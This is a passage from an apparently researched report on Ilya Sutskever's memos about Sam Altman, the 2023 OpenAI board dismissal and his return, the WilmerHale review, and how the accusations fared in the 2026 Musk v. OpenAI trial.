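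The quarrel over Toner's article is more closely connected to safety, because the article included some implied criticism of OpenAI's safety policy. At the trial, McCauley discussed the allegation that Altman had misquoted her to get rid of Toner. If he did, he used a falsehood against a board member who had criticised the company on safety. But even Sutskever disapproved of the article, so people could object to it without wanting to weaken safety at OpenAI.

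### Evidence that management was the reason

The harm Sutskever described in the memo was also fairly ordinary. According to Fortune, he wrote that Altman's lying was reducing trust and productivity. That autumn he reportedly told other directors that Altman's promotion of Pachocki fitted a long-running habit of setting employees against one another. If the Brockman memo is mostly about bullying, as Hagey reported, it has no obvious connection with AGI either. But most of the Altman memo is still unseen, and Eddy had a reason to choose passages that made it look like office politics.

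Murati's testimony matters here because most of the material came from her. According to Peters (2026), a reporter for The Verge, she said under oath that her criticism of Altman was "completely management related". She apparently counted even the GPT-4 Turbo episode as a management problem. That makes sense for a chief technology officer, who cannot run a release properly if her boss misreports what the lawyers think.

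Sutskever's public statements after the dismissal offer little support for the safety reading. When he left OpenAI in May 2024, he wrote that he was "confident" the company would build safe and beneficial AGI under Altman, Brockman and Murati (Fortune, 2024). Six months earlier, he had voted to remove Altman and Brockman from the board. The message is weak evidence of what he thought, because departing executives often say generous things they don't quite believe, and he still owned a large stake in the company. But he was not much more critical under oath. Asked in 2025 why he had left, he said he had "a big new vision" that suited a new company better. He had named that company Safe Superintelligence, but when Molo asked about its purpose, he said it was to do "a new and different kind of research".

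Hinton disagreed, telling Bloomberg in June 2024 that people like Sutskever "wanted significant resources to be spent on safety" and that people interested in profits, like Altman, did not. Hinton knows Sutskever well but did not work at OpenAI. His explanation is plausible because Sutskever helped lead a safety team that depended on a large share of the company's computing power. However, none of the known passages in the memo complains about resources for safety.

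The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concluded from the deposition that the attempt to remove Altman was "mostly not a fight over AI safety" and concerned "ordinary business issues", though he does not mean that these were minor. He also argues that Altman's side gained by blaming the dismissal on effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has supported much research on AI risk. People who believed that zealots had fired Altman over imagined dangers had less reason to ask whether he had lied. Mowshowitz sympathises with people who worry about AI risk and has an interest in clearing them of blame. The deposition does support him on who started the attempt to remove Altman, because Sutskever and Murati supplied the case and neither was known as an effective altruist.

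### Achiam's defence of Altman

Achiam, the OpenAI executive who vouched for Altman's character after the deposition became public, also wrote that it "kills" him to see the "tawdry, extreme stuff" people will believe about Altman. He expected the record to show that Altman had tried to make the world better and succeeded.

Achiam's reputation for challenging powerful people about safety makes it harder to dismiss him as someone who did not care about the risks. He testified in May 2026 that he interrupted Musk's farewell speech in 2018, a few months after joining OpenAI, to call Musk's plans for AGI at Tesla unsafe and reckless. He said Musk called him a jackass. Dario Amodei and another colleague gave him a gold statue of the rear half of a donkey, with an inscription urging him never to stop being "a jackass for safety".

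Achiam's defence still does not directly answer the argument about the button. If controlling AGI requires unusual honesty, being "no more flawed than anyone" is not enough. Achiam would have to show that Altman is unusually honest, or argue that results matter more than candour. His prediction that Altman will have succeeded comes close to the second argument, but the directors in 2023 had to decide without knowing the result.

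### Where the two readings conflict

Some of the disagreement is about what "safety" means. WilmerHale, the law firm that later reviewed the dismissal, found that concerns about product safety had not caused it. That can be true even if Sutskever feared what Altman would do with AGI, because a person can be unfit to control a future technology even if current products are safe. A complaint about management is also compatible with that fear, because executives who receive contradictory information cannot judge risks well. Sutskever said roughly this at the trial. He most likely had collected complaints about management and thought AGI made them intolerable.

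The readings conflict over what the board should have done. Directors with a management problem would normally warn the chief executive or give him a strong deputy before dismissing him, and weigh his successes against his faults. Altman was very good at raising money and launching products. On the argument about the button, those talents made the problem worse, because they brought him closer to AGI. A promise to improve would not have reassured the directors much either, since they would have had to rely on Altman to tell them whether he was keeping it.

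The two readings of the complaint also lead to different expectations of how Sutskever would act. He signed a letter supporting Altman's return within days of the firing, and later said he did so to keep OpenAI from being destroyed. This is easy to understand if he mainly thought Altman was a bad manager, because a badly managed company is better than none. If he thought it dangerous to let Altman control AGI, signing is harder to explain, unless he believed OpenAI's collapse would leave AGI to somebody worse.

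## How the memos led to Altman's dismissal, and why it was reversed

Toner and McCauley already distrusted Altman when Sutskever's memos reached them, and they took the memos as confirmation. According to Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v Altman day 9* (2026), a report on Sutskever's day in court, the board relied on the Altman memo "in part" when it voted to dismiss Altman. Sutskever's vote probably mattered more than his memos, because the three independent directors had no majority without it and he favoured termination before he sent them anything in writing.

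The directors knew how Altman dealt with the board, but they worked elsewhere and saw little of how he dealt with his own executives. Sutskever's memos described similar conduct inside the company and included screenshots of messages as support. The screenshots may have mattered most to D'Angelo, who most likely asked for them.

### What the directors already held against Altman

Toner explained her reasons on a podcast in May 2024. *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (Hetzner, 2024) quoted her saying that Altman had for years been "withholding information, misrepresenting things that were happening at the company" and sometimes "outright lying to the board". She said the directors learned about ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. They also had wrong information about GPT-4's safety approvals and the unreported test in India.

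Another complaint was that Altman had not told the board he had taken ownership of OpenAI's investment fund, according to thezvi's summary of Hagey's reporting. Altman described the arrangement as temporary and made for tax reasons. That may well be true, but he held no shares in OpenAI itself, and directors who thought he had no financial interests to declare would have wanted him to tell them about the fund. Futurism's *Trial by Fire*, which retells Hagey's book, suggests that the trouble over the fund gave Sutskever an opportunity to approach Toner. Sutskever himself testified only about the departures that had changed the board's majority.

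Toner also explained why the directors had put up with this for so long. She said that Altman had an "innocuous-sounding explanation" whenever they raised a concern, and that all four directors who fired him eventually decided they could not believe what he told them. They expected another smooth answer, which helps explain why they never confronted him with the memos. That expectation was not a very good reason, because innocuous explanations are sometimes true, and the directors could have checked his answers with Kwon or against the DSB's records.

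Altman disputes Toner's description of him. At the trial he called himself "an honest and trustworthy business person", said he was unaware of some of the specific accusations, and criticised how the board handled his removal, ABC7 News reported.

### The dispute over Toner's paper

In October 2023 Toner and her co-authors published a paper that compared OpenAI's approach to safety unfavourably with Anthropic's. Altman was furious. Toner says he then began "lying to other board members" to push her off the board. By her account, this made the directors more inclined to fire him, which they were "already talking pretty seriously" about doing.

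According to Hagey, the lie was Altman's claim to Sutskever that McCauley wanted Toner to leave. Such a claim would have been useful to Altman, who presumably needed four votes to remove Toner, since four were enough to remove Brockman from the board that November. Altman and Brockman had two votes, so they needed Sutskever and either McCauley or D'Angelo. If Sutskever believed that McCauley was in favour, he would have thought his own vote could settle the matter.

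Sutskever disapproved of the paper and at one point supported removing Toner. If Altman misquoted McCauley to him, Altman had used him against a colleague, and finding that out would help explain why he voted with Toner a few weeks later. But Sutskever testified that he did not remember the details of his conversation with Altman about Toner's future. McCauley can say what she told Altman, but only Altman and Sutskever know what Altman told Sutskever. Altman might also have exaggerated mild annoyance on McCauley's part, which would be less serious than inventing her opinion.

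If Toner had been removed, Sutskever, D'Angelo and McCauley would still have been three of the five remaining directors, enough to dismiss Altman. A replacement friendly to Altman would have split the board three against three and protected him. If the directors thought he was about to replace Toner with an ally, they had a reason to act quickly.

### The vote and the announcement

Sutskever, D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley met on a secret video call on 16 November, according to Futurism. They voted 4–0 to dismiss Altman. Neither he nor Brockman took part. The next day, Friday 17 November, Sutskever himself told Altman (Fortune, 2023) on another video call.

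The directors announced the dismissal the same day and made Murati interim chief executive (Fortune, 2023). They said Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board". This fairly summarized Toner's own complaints, but it was a much milder charge than the "consistent pattern of lying" on the first page of the memo. The directors also left out everything Sutskever had written about how Altman treated his executives, even though those executives now had to decide whether to stay.

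Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor, but its chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified that nobody told him in advance that the board would remove Altman and that he never got clarity on why, according to The Next Web's *Nadella feared Microsoft would become the next IBM*. Microsoft had put $13 billion into OpenAI, including $10 billion in 2023, and Nadella told the court he had wanted to protect the investment and fight for it.

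### Why the directors did not explain themselves

Hagey's explanation is that the directors were protecting Murati and counting on her to keep the staff calm while they looked for a permanent chief executive. They could hardly show employees the Altman memo without revealing her as its main source, since her name is in several headings and her written review of Altman takes up two pages. The memo also named Lightcap, Kwon, Yoon and others who still worked at the company and had not agreed to be witnesses against Altman.

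As thezvi points out, this does not explain why the directors kept their reasons from Murati herself. In his summary of Hagey's account, they asked her to run the company without telling her why they had fired Altman. This is odd, because Sutskever thought he had probably shown her the finished memo. Both accounts can be true. Murati knew what she had complained about, but she may not have known which complaints the directors had acted on or what other information they had, and she needed to know this before she could defend the decision.

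Protecting Murati cannot be the whole explanation either, because Toner still refused to discuss specific incidents three weeks later. Robison (2023), in *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced*, reported that Toner would say only that the dismissal concerned trust, not AI safety. By then the new board had promised an outside review, and Toner gave her first long interview only after that review had finished.

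With so little information, outsiders offered their own explanations. Vinod Khosla, an early investor, publicly blamed the directors' "religion of 'effective altruism'", and others speculated that a frightening technical discovery had prompted the dismissal. Toner later denied that a discovery had scared the directors and wrote that they had not wanted to slow OpenAI's work. She wrote this only after Altman had been reinstated and she had stepped down from the board.

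At a private meeting after the dismissal, executives told the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not come back, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with its mission. Sutskever testified that Toner replied that it would be consistent, and that she said so even more directly than his paraphrase. Toner does not deny the substance of this account, and told The Wall Street Journal that even the company's destruction might "align with the mission".

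Her position is a defensible reading of the Charter, which puts humanity ahead of the company. But she was talking to people whose jobs and savings depended on OpenAI and who had not heard what Altman was accused of doing. If they had known about the fund, the misreported approvals and the alleged lie about McCauley, some of them might at least have understood why she thought the risk was worth taking.

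### The staff letter and Altman's return

While Murati held Altman's job, he texted her to ask whether things were moving "directionally good or bad", and she answered, "Sam this is very bad," according to messages shown at the trial and reported by Fortune. Over the weekend she pressed the directors for a fuller justification, did not get one that satisfied her, and joined the effort to bring Altman back. On Sunday night the directors replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming site Twitch.

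Murati's stated reasons for changing sides concern how the directors behaved. She later testified that she had wanted Altman to stay and that the board had not followed a process people could trust. Hagey's account, as thezvi reads it, also attributes the change largely to the directors' poor communication. Murati never withdrew her complaints about Altman, but she seems to have wanted someone to deal with his behaviour rather than dismiss him abruptly with no plan for what came next.

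By Monday 20 November, nearly all of OpenAI's employees, including Murati, had signed a letter to the board threatening to leave unless the directors resigned and reinstated Altman. The threat was credible because Microsoft had offered all of them jobs, so they could leave together and keep working with Altman. They did not need to decide whether he had lied, because they could see that their colleagues were leaving and that the directors would not explain why they had dismissed him.

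Sutskever signed too. Hetzner and Ivanova (2023) reported that morning in *Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI cofounder who helped oust CEO Sam Altman* that he "deeply regrets" his part in the dismissal and was threatening to quit unless the board, of which he was still a member, resigned.

Toner resisted pressure to resign. She said that one of OpenAI's lawyers told her the dismissal might destroy the company and that she would breach her fiduciary duties unless she resigned at once. She called this an intimidation tactic. The lawyer was treating the company's survival as her duty, but OpenAI had told every investor in writing that its mission came first.

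Altman returned five days after his dismissal. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their board seats, and D'Angelo, who had probably asked for the screenshots, was the only one of the four who stayed. The new board consisted of D'Angelo, the economist Lawrence Summers, and Bret Taylor, a former Salesforce executive, who became chairman.

### Why Sutskever changed sides

Sutskever told the jury in May 2026 that "I felt that, had I not done this, the company would be destroyed", according to Calcalist's *Ilya Sutskever reveals $7 billion OpenAI fortune during trial*. Asked about the reversal, he also called it "a Hail Mary", an American football term for a desperate last throw, Piedmont Exedra reports. In his earlier deposition, he said he could imagine extreme circumstances in which OpenAI's destruction would serve its mission, but that in November 2023 his answer was "definitely 'No'".

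Sutskever seems to have recognized the danger late. He had not expected the staff to feel strongly about Altman either way. Reuters reported his testimony that he avoided the internet for most of the weekend and did not at first know about Microsoft's plan to hire Altman, Brockman and their colleagues. This fits his later view that the process was rushed because the board was inexperienced "in board matters". He was a member of that board and had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year, but had apparently thought very little about what would happen afterward.

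Sutskever gave up on the dismissal because of what it was doing to OpenAI. His explanation did not include a withdrawal of the memos, and he has not said that Altman turned out to be honest or that he had misunderstood a message. His signature on the letter is therefore little evidence of whether the accusations were true, though many people at the time must have read it as a retraction.

### The talks with Anthropic

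That weekend the directors also discussed a merger with Anthropic, a competitor. In Sutskever's account, Toner told the other directors on a call on Saturday 18 November, or possibly the Sunday, that she and Anthropic had been in contact about a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. He did not know who had made the first approach. He then joined a second call with Dario and Daniela Amodei and at least one other person from Anthropic. The Anthropic participants expressed excitement and raised practical obstacles, which he could not describe, and the talks ended after an "extremely brief" period.

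The merger could have made Dario Amodei head of OpenAI, as Drew noted in The Information. Sutskever was "very unhappy" about the idea. He testified that the other directors were "a lot more supportive" and that none opposed it. Toner struck him as the most supportive, though he could not say for certain that he remembered anyone arguing for it.

Toner disputed the account on social media soon after the transcript came out, according to Marketing AI Institute. The Institute says Sutskever had identified her as the person who suggested the merger, but he testified only that she had reported the proposal to the board and seemed keenest on it. She would contradict him by denying that she supported the merger, but not by denying that it was her idea. He was on both calls, but people can easily misremember who sounded most supportive two years earlier. At the trial he confirmed that the directors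 had met Anthropic about a merger, and said he was "not excited" about it.

The talks probably made it easier for Sutskever to accept Altman's return, though this is an inference from the timing, and he has not said that the merger proposal influenced him. His memo on Altman had criticised Altman for failing to reject Amodei's demand to run all of OpenAI's research, and now his fellow directors were considering putting Amodei in charge of the whole company. By Sunday, the realistic alternatives to Altman's return were a merger Sutskever did not want or a company with hardly any staff.

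### Sutskever's shares

Sutskever had a reported $4 billion stake to lose if OpenAI collapsed. Hemmadi (2026) explains in *Sutskever had US$4B stake in OpenAI during board coup* that the figure comes from text messages Lightcap, Altman and Nadella exchanged in November 2023. They were discussing OpenAI's finances because Nadella had offered to hire its staff. Sutskever testified that his stake was worth about $5 billion in November 2025 and about $7 billion in May 2026. The $7 billion stake makes him one of OpenAI's largest individual shareholders, according to Bloomberg Law's *Sutskever Says His OpenAI Stake Worth About $7 Billion* (2026).

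These figures are hard to reconcile. A $4 billion stake would be 5 percent of a company reportedly worth $80 billion in 2023, while a $7 billion stake would be about 0.8 percent of $852 billion, the valuation The Next Web gives for 2026. New investors may have diluted his holding, he may have sold shares, or the figure in the texts may have been too high. Either amount would be a large financial interest for almost anyone.

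Molo asked Sutskever in the deposition whether, on the Saturday after the dismissal, he had worried about losing his equity. "I was not concerned," Sutskever said. His past decisions give this some support. He told the jury that he had once turned down $6 million a year at Google to join OpenAI, and he had just voted for a dismissal that put the shares at risk. But his answer covered only Saturday, when by his own account he was not following the news. He signed the letter on Monday, after learning how many people might leave.

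Sutskever's stated reason for supporting the reversal was to save OpenAI, which would also protect the value of his shares. No outsider can separate the two motives, and he may not be able to either. When he testified, he still held the stake and thought OpenAI was probably paying his legal fees. If either had influenced his testimony, he would probably have been gentler about Altman.

### Whether publishing the memos would have changed the outcome

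According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, the directors failed to persuade executives and employees that Altman should go. thezvi thinks OpenAI could easily have carried on under someone else if events had gone differently, and he counts the failure to disclose information promptly among the directors' worst mistakes. The directors may have lost because they kept 52 pages of evidence to themselves.

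Publishing the Altman memo that weekend would probably have gone badly. Reporters and staff would have called the people named in it within hours, and Sutskever had checked almost none of it with them. Kwon might have confirmed that he never cleared GPT-4 Turbo. Lightcap, the supposed source for the Y Combinator story, was texting with Altman and Nadella during the crisis and was unlikely to help the board. The line about Brockman's departure from Stripe would have looked malicious. Murati, whose support the directors needed, would have learned at the same time as everyone else that her private messages were public.

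The directors had a better option, which was to publish what they knew at first hand:

| Complaint | Who could have vouched for it without Murati |
|---|---|
| Wrong information about approvals for GPT-4 | Toner, using the paperwork she had asked for |
| No notice of ChatGPT's launch | The directors themselves |
| Ownership of the investment fund | The fund's legal records |
| Silence about the test in India | McCauley, who heard about it from an employee |
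| The alleged lie about McCauley and Toner | McCauley and Sutskever |

One page of this would not have exposed any employee who had spoken in confidence, as long as McCauley left out the name of the person who told her about India. It would also have matched the public charge about Altman's candour with the board much better than the memo did. The last item could have been the most persuasive if Sutskever had been willing to say publicly what Altman told him.

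Such a page might have kept Murati, whom the executives were most likely to follow, on the directors' side or at least neutral. It might also have given Nadella a reason to wait a few days before offering everyone a job. It would have been much less likely to turn several hundred employees against Altman. Many of them liked him, the value of their shares depended on the company surviving, and ChatGPT's success outweighed a missing approval. Once Microsoft had promised to hire them all, they could follow Altman without finding out whether the directors were right.

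## How the accusations were examined afterwards, by a law firm and in court

Altman got his job back before anyone had established whether Sutskever's accusations were true. The law firm WilmerHale then investigated the dismissal for OpenAI's new board from December 2023 to March 2024. It had wide access to people and documents, but OpenAI published only a short summary of its findings. In the spring of 2026, jurors in Oakland heard witnesses describe much of the same history in public during the trial of Musk's lawsuit. Their verdict was about whether he had sued too late.

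### Who oversaw the WilmerHale review

The new board put Taylor and Summers, two of its three members, in charge of the review. They interviewed several law firms and chose Anjan Sahni and Hallie Levin of WilmerHale, as OpenAI (2023) announced that December. It made sense to leave out the third member, D'Angelo, because he had voted for the dismissal and was a witness to it.

Taylor and Summers took no part in the quarrel, but they joined the board when Altman returned, just after nearly all the staff had threatened to leave over his firing. A finding against Altman could have started the same crisis again. This gives outsiders a reason to want the lawyers' reasoning as well as the committee's conclusion, though it doesn't show that Taylor and Summers steered the lawyers.

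WilmerHale could check far more than Sutskever had. In its March 2024 summary, OpenAI wrote that the firm had interviewed dozens of people, including former directors and executives, and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. The lawyers looked at "management and governance issues that had been brought to the prior Board's attention", and at others they discovered on their own. Their review almost certainly covered Sutskever's complaints, since he had sent them to half of that board. But OpenAI did not mention the memos or name any interviewees in the summary. Kwon, Lightcap and Yoon could each have clarified an episode in the Altman memo, but it is not publicly known whether WilmerHale asked them.

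### What WilmerHale concluded

Most of the published conclusions are about the old board's decision, not about what Altman did:

| WilmerHale's conclusion, as OpenAI summarised it | What it means for the accusations |
|---|---|
| A breakdown in trust between the old board and Altman led to the dismissal | The directors stopped believing him; it leaves open whether they were right to |
| The board's public statement of 17 November accurately gave its reasons | The directors really did act over candour and were not hiding another motive |
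| The board acted quickly, without a full inquiry and without hearing Altman's side | The accusations had not been properly tested when the directors voted |
| The decision did not arise from concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, finances, or statements to investors, customers or business partners | Statements to directors and to OpenAI's own executives are not on this list |
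| The board had the discretion to dismiss Altman, but his conduct "did not mandate removal" | Altman could lawfully have been dismissed or kept |

The last conclusion is the one most favourable to Altman, but it does not show that WilmerHale found no lies. A board that catches its chief executive in a lie can also reprimand him, supervise him more closely or decide that he is worth keeping anyway. The wording would fit equally well if WilmerHale found that Altman had told several lies, none grave enough to require his removal, or that he had told none and the directors had misunderstood him.

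The list of concerns that WilmerHale ruled out also omits Toner's main complaint, that Altman had misled the board, and Sutskever's, that Altman had misled and undermined his executives. People have still cited the list as if it cleared Altman of dishonesty in general.

The review did not side entirely with Altman. Taylor told reporters that the review had found the old board "acted in good faith", according to OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024). The lawyers also accepted that the directors had expected the dismissal to ease problems inside the company and had not foreseen the upheaval. This matches Sutskever's later testimony that he had not expected the staff to feel strongly. The finding that nobody had made a full inquiry also matches his admission that he had not asked the people he named.

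OpenAI published even less about Brockman. Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *OpenAI has 'full confidence' in CEO Sam Altman after investigation* reports Taylor's remarks about a breakdown in trust between the old board and "Sam and Greg", but the written summary mentions a loss of trust only in Altman, and the conclusion about conduct also covers only him. OpenAI published no finding on Brockman's behaviour, though a whole memo was about it and the board declared its full confidence in him too.

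Taylor said the board's decision to back Altman and Brockman was unanimous. Until OpenAI added three directors that day, the board consisted of Taylor, Summers and D'Angelo, so D'Angelo apparently agreed. He had read the memos, voted to dismiss Altman and then learned what WilmerHale had found. His agreement is some evidence that the accusations looked weaker after an investigation. He may instead have thought the accusations were sound but that OpenAI could not survive a second attempt to replace Altman.

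### The missing written report

Farrow and Marantz reported in The New Yorker that WilmerHale never produced a written report. The defence is that the firm did not need to. OpenAI says only that the lawyers briefed the committee several times, which is consistent with there being no written report.

Other news coverage assumed that a report existed. OODA Loop wrote that the lawyers had submitted one, and PYMNTS's *Musk Moves to Exclude Law Firm's OpenAI Probe From Jury* (2026), summarising Reuters, said OpenAI had not made it public. Musk's lawyers later asked the court to exclude the review and attached five exhibits, none of which was a report: board resolutions, OpenAI's press release, two sets of emails about press coverage and a social media post by Murati. The absence of a report fits Farrow and Marantz's account but doesn't prove it, because OpenAI could have withheld one as confidential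 legal advice.

The defence is reasonable if only the committee's own needs are considered. Taylor and Summers had to decide whether to keep Altman, and lawyers can advise on that in a meeting. A written report could have leaked, or Musk's lawyers could have demanded it. But without one, the three directors who joined in March 2024 (Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Nicole Seligman and Fidji Simo) would have had to rely on what Taylor, Summers and the lawyers told them. That is an awkward position for a board whose predecessors had complained of not getting reliable information.

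OpenAI treated the review as settling the matter. Its committee said it was "pleased to conclude this review", Altman rejoined the board, and Taylor described the affair as "simply a breakdown in trust", OODA Loop reported. The review settled whether Altman would keep his job, but OpenAI published no finding on any particular episode, so outsiders could not learn from it whether he had lied to Murati about GPT-4 Turbo or promised two scientists the same role.

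Some of the changes OpenAI announced alongside the summary would have been useful in 2023. It created an anonymous whistleblower hotline, which might have given Murati a way to complain without going through Sutskever. It also tightened its conflict-of-interest policy; the old directors had complained that Altman had not told them he owned the investment fund. OpenAI did not connect either change to these complaints.

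### Why a case about a charity turned on honesty

The accusations came up again in Musk's lawsuit, although the suit was not about how Altman treated his executives. By the trial, Musk's two main claims were that Altman and Brockman had breached a charitable trust by diverting assets given for a charitable purpose, and that they had unjustly enriched themselves. He also accused Microsoft of helping them. According to OPB, he wanted up to $150 billion paid to the nonprofit, the for-profit company unwound, and both men removed from their leadership roles.

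Much of the evidence about the charity came from informal messages and conversations, so jurors had to decide whose account to believe. Musk testified that he knew of early discussions about a for-profit company but that Altman reassured him OpenAI would remain a nonprofit, Reuters reported. In a 2017 email that the jury saw, Altman told Musk he was still "enthusiastic about the non profit structure!" Jurors who thought Altman habitually told people what they wanted to hear would have found it easier to believe that he had misled Musk. The Altman memo supported that view of him, and it came from a co-founder who was not on Musk's side.

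The dismissal also gave Musk an argument that did not depend on the memos being accurate. According to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* (2026), his lawyers cited Microsoft's part in bringing Altman back as evidence that OpenAI's leaders no longer served the charity. If the nonprofit's directors could lawfully dismiss the chief executive but could not keep him out, Musk could argue that they no longer controlled their own company. One of his lawyers, Marc Toberoff, said Microsoft had been "instrumental" in Altman's return and in choosing the new board. Nadella denied demanding Altman's reinstatement and testified that Microsoft was trying to stabilise OpenAI, ABC7 News reported.

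Evidence about character could also hurt Musk. In a pretrial ruling, Judge Gonzalez Rogers wrote that his "credibility and potential financial incentives are directly at issue" and let OpenAI question him about his competing company, xAI.

### What the judge let the jury hear

In February 2026 Musk's lawyers asked Judge Gonzalez Rogers to keep the WilmerHale review from the jury. They argued that OpenAI would present a one-sided summary while limiting their ability to examine the review's scope or independence. They also argued that jurors might trust a prominent firm's name instead of weighing the facts themselves. She largely agreed on 25 March in *Pretrial Order No. 2* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). She ruled on some press articles in the same order and dealt with other evidence during the trial.

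| Evidence | Judge's decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| WilmerHale's findings and OpenAI's press release about them | Excluded | It would take a "mini-trial" to test the investigation |
| The fact that OpenAI had consulted lawyers about the dismissal | Allowed | Unsurprising, and says nothing about who was right |
| Hagey's Wall Street Journal article, including passages read to McCauley in her deposition | Excluded | Hearsay; no trial witness had written it |
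| Toner's deposition answers about an Economist article that she and McCauley wrote | Allowed | Toner was answering for her own words |
| The New Yorker's profile of Altman | Judge stopped Molo when he raised it | Not reported |
| The dangers of AI in general | Mostly excluded | The case was about a charity, not AI safety |

Taylor gave evidence on 11 May, soon after Sutskever. The order prevented him from telling jurors that a leading law firm had investigated the dismissal and that OpenAI had relied on its findings, which would have been the company's best short answer to the memos. The order also prevented Musk from using the two best-known press accounts of Altman's conduct. The jurors therefore had to judge the accusations mainly by hearing from the people who had made them, which was probably fairer to both sides.

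Hearsay is a statement made outside court and offered as proof of what it asserts. The rule against it makes much of the Altman memo hard to use as proof of its claims. Sutskever could tell jurors what he had written and believed, but his repeating Murati's account of what Lightcap had told her would not be good evidence of why Altman left Y Combinator. OpenAI does not seem to have tried to exclude the memo as hearsay before the trial. Its two motions in the March order were aimed at an AI-safety expert and at articles and social media posts.

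Law360 reported that Gonzalez Rogers repeatedly stopped both sides from offering evidence about AI safety and would not let lawyers answer jurors' questions about it. These limits excluded the most serious version of Sutskever's case. He could mention safe AGI in passing, but nobody asked the jury whether Altman was fit to control it.

### Sutskever as a witness for both sides

Sutskever confirmed in testimony on 11 May that he had written the Altman memo and that Altman had set executives against one another. Musk's lawyers wanted this testimony from him, and he did not retract the accusations.

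Sutskever then helped OpenAI on the question the trial was supposed to decide. According to ABC7 News, he testified that nobody had promised that OpenAI would remain a nonprofit, and said, "The mission of OpenAI is larger than the structure." OpenAI's lead trial lawyer, William Savitt, said afterwards that this meant there had been no promise that could have created a charitable trust. Sutskever also said he had admired Musk early on, but that Musk's demand for a controlling stake "just felt aggressive to me" (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'*).

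Sutskever's evidence about promises was limited to what he had heard and read, which did not cover everything that had passed between Musk and Altman. Law360 reported that Altman had written to Musk in 2015 about a "pure play" nonprofit. Jurors could decide whether that amounted to a promise.

This mixture makes Sutskever a more credible witness on the memo, since someone trying to bring Altman down would be unlikely to go out of his way to weaken Musk's case for removing him. But Sutskever's stake in OpenAI is a reason to be cautious about what he said in the company's favour.

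### Toner and McCauley on a "pattern of behavior"

Toner told jurors by video that the directors themselves had used the phrase "a pattern of behavior". Bloomberg Government attributes a longer version of the phrase to former board members in general, and Toner said "we", so McCauley may well have shared the description. Toner spoke the full sentence that the press quoted, about Altman's honesty, candour and resistance to oversight.

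The phrase closely resembles Sutskever's "consistent pattern of lying", but Toner and McCauley may have picked up his wording, since they had read his memo and discussed Altman with him before they voted. The resemblance is therefore weaker support for his accusation than it seems. Their evidence is most useful on what they experienced themselves.

The directors described Altman as resisting their oversight, while Sutskever wrote mostly about how Altman dealt with executives. If both accounts are true, they are strong evidence that Altman behaved similarly towards the people above and below him. But the directors' testimony cannot confirm what Altman told Pachocki or how he treated Murati, because the directors were not there.

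### Altman's cross-examination

Altman testified the day after Sutskever. When his own lawyer asked him about Musk's claim that he and Brockman had tried to steal a charity, Altman said it was difficult "to even wrap my head around that framing", DW reported. Molo then began the cross-examination by asking Altman whether he was completely trustworthy and whether the jury should believe him.

Altman conceded that he had not always been truthful in his life, OPB reported. When Molo told him that people Altman had done business with had called him deceptive and a liar, he answered, "I have heard people say that." He said he disagreed with the witnesses who had described him as dishonest.

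These answers made headlines but settled very little. Molo's reported questions about lying mostly concerned Altman's reputation. Molo does not seem to have asked which lawyer, if any, had told Altman that GPT-4 Turbo could skip its safety review.

Molo challenged one statement that outsiders can check, Altman's 2023 testimony to the US Senate that he had no equity in OpenAI. Tech Brew's *Altman's day in court* reports that Molo suggested this was misleading. Altman acknowledged at the trial that he has an indirect interest through Y Combinator, which owns part of OpenAI, but he has repeatedly said that he owns no shares directly. Whether he misled the senators depends on whether they would have understood "equity" to include a small indirect holding, and many people probably would have wanted to hear about it. The point resembles Toner's complaint about the investment fund more than anything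 known to be in the memos.

Altman's lawyers complained in a brief that Molo had produced "a parade of unsubstantiated allegations". The complaint was reasonable for second-hand stories, such as the one about Y Combinator, but weaker for the testimony of Murati, Toner and McCauley, who had described under oath what they had seen themselves.

### The verdict of 18 May 2026

The nine jurors decided unanimously in less than two hours that Musk had sued too late. The limit was three years, and he had filed in 2024. WMOT's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) explains that the jurors must have believed Musk was aware of the actions he complained about more than three years before he sued. Musk had said he did not realise that Altman and Brockman had betrayed the charity until late 2022, when Microsoft's $10 billion investment became known.

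The jury was advisory, so the decision was formally the judge's. Gonzalez Rogers immediately accepted the verdict and dismissed the claims from the bench, including the one against Microsoft. She said there was "a substantial amount of evidence to support the jury's finding" and promised a brief written ruling. Law360 reported that the jurors did not decide on Microsoft's role or on OpenAI's argument that Musk's own misconduct should bar him from a remedy. They also did not decide whether Altman and Brockman had breached a charitable trust.

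So neither the jury nor the judge, in her remarks from the bench, decided whether anything in the memos was true. A juror could have believed every accusation in the Altman memo and still voted this way, because Sutskever wrote it in 2023, at least two years after the date by which Musk needed to have noticed the alleged breach. Even a full verdict on Musk's claims would have covered what OpenAI's founders had promised him and what they had done with the charity's assets, rather than the episodes in the memo.

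Altman's honesty may have been relevant to the deadline, because jurors might have excused the delay if they had thought that his reassurances kept Musk from seeing what was happening. They did not excuse it, but this is poor evidence that they trusted Altman. OpenAI had announced its for-profit subsidiary in 2019, and jurors may have thought that anyone in Musk's position should have worked out the rest, whatever Altman was telling him.

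Both sides overstated what the jury had decided. Savitt said the verdict confirmed that the lawsuit was a "hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor", although the jury had not ruled on Musk's motives. Musk called the decision a "calendar technicality", which fairly describes how narrow it was, but he then said there was no question that Altman and Brockman had stolen a charity, which the jury had not found either.

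Musk said he would file an appeal with the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a calendar technicality* (2026). It is unclear how far the appeal had got by December 2026. Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that the judge suggested he would have a hard time, because the deadline for suing depended on facts and appeals courts are reluctant to overturn a jury's factual findings. If he won the appeal, the most likely result would be further proceedings over the charity, with another chance to question Altman about the memos.

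### Regulators, legislators and securities filings

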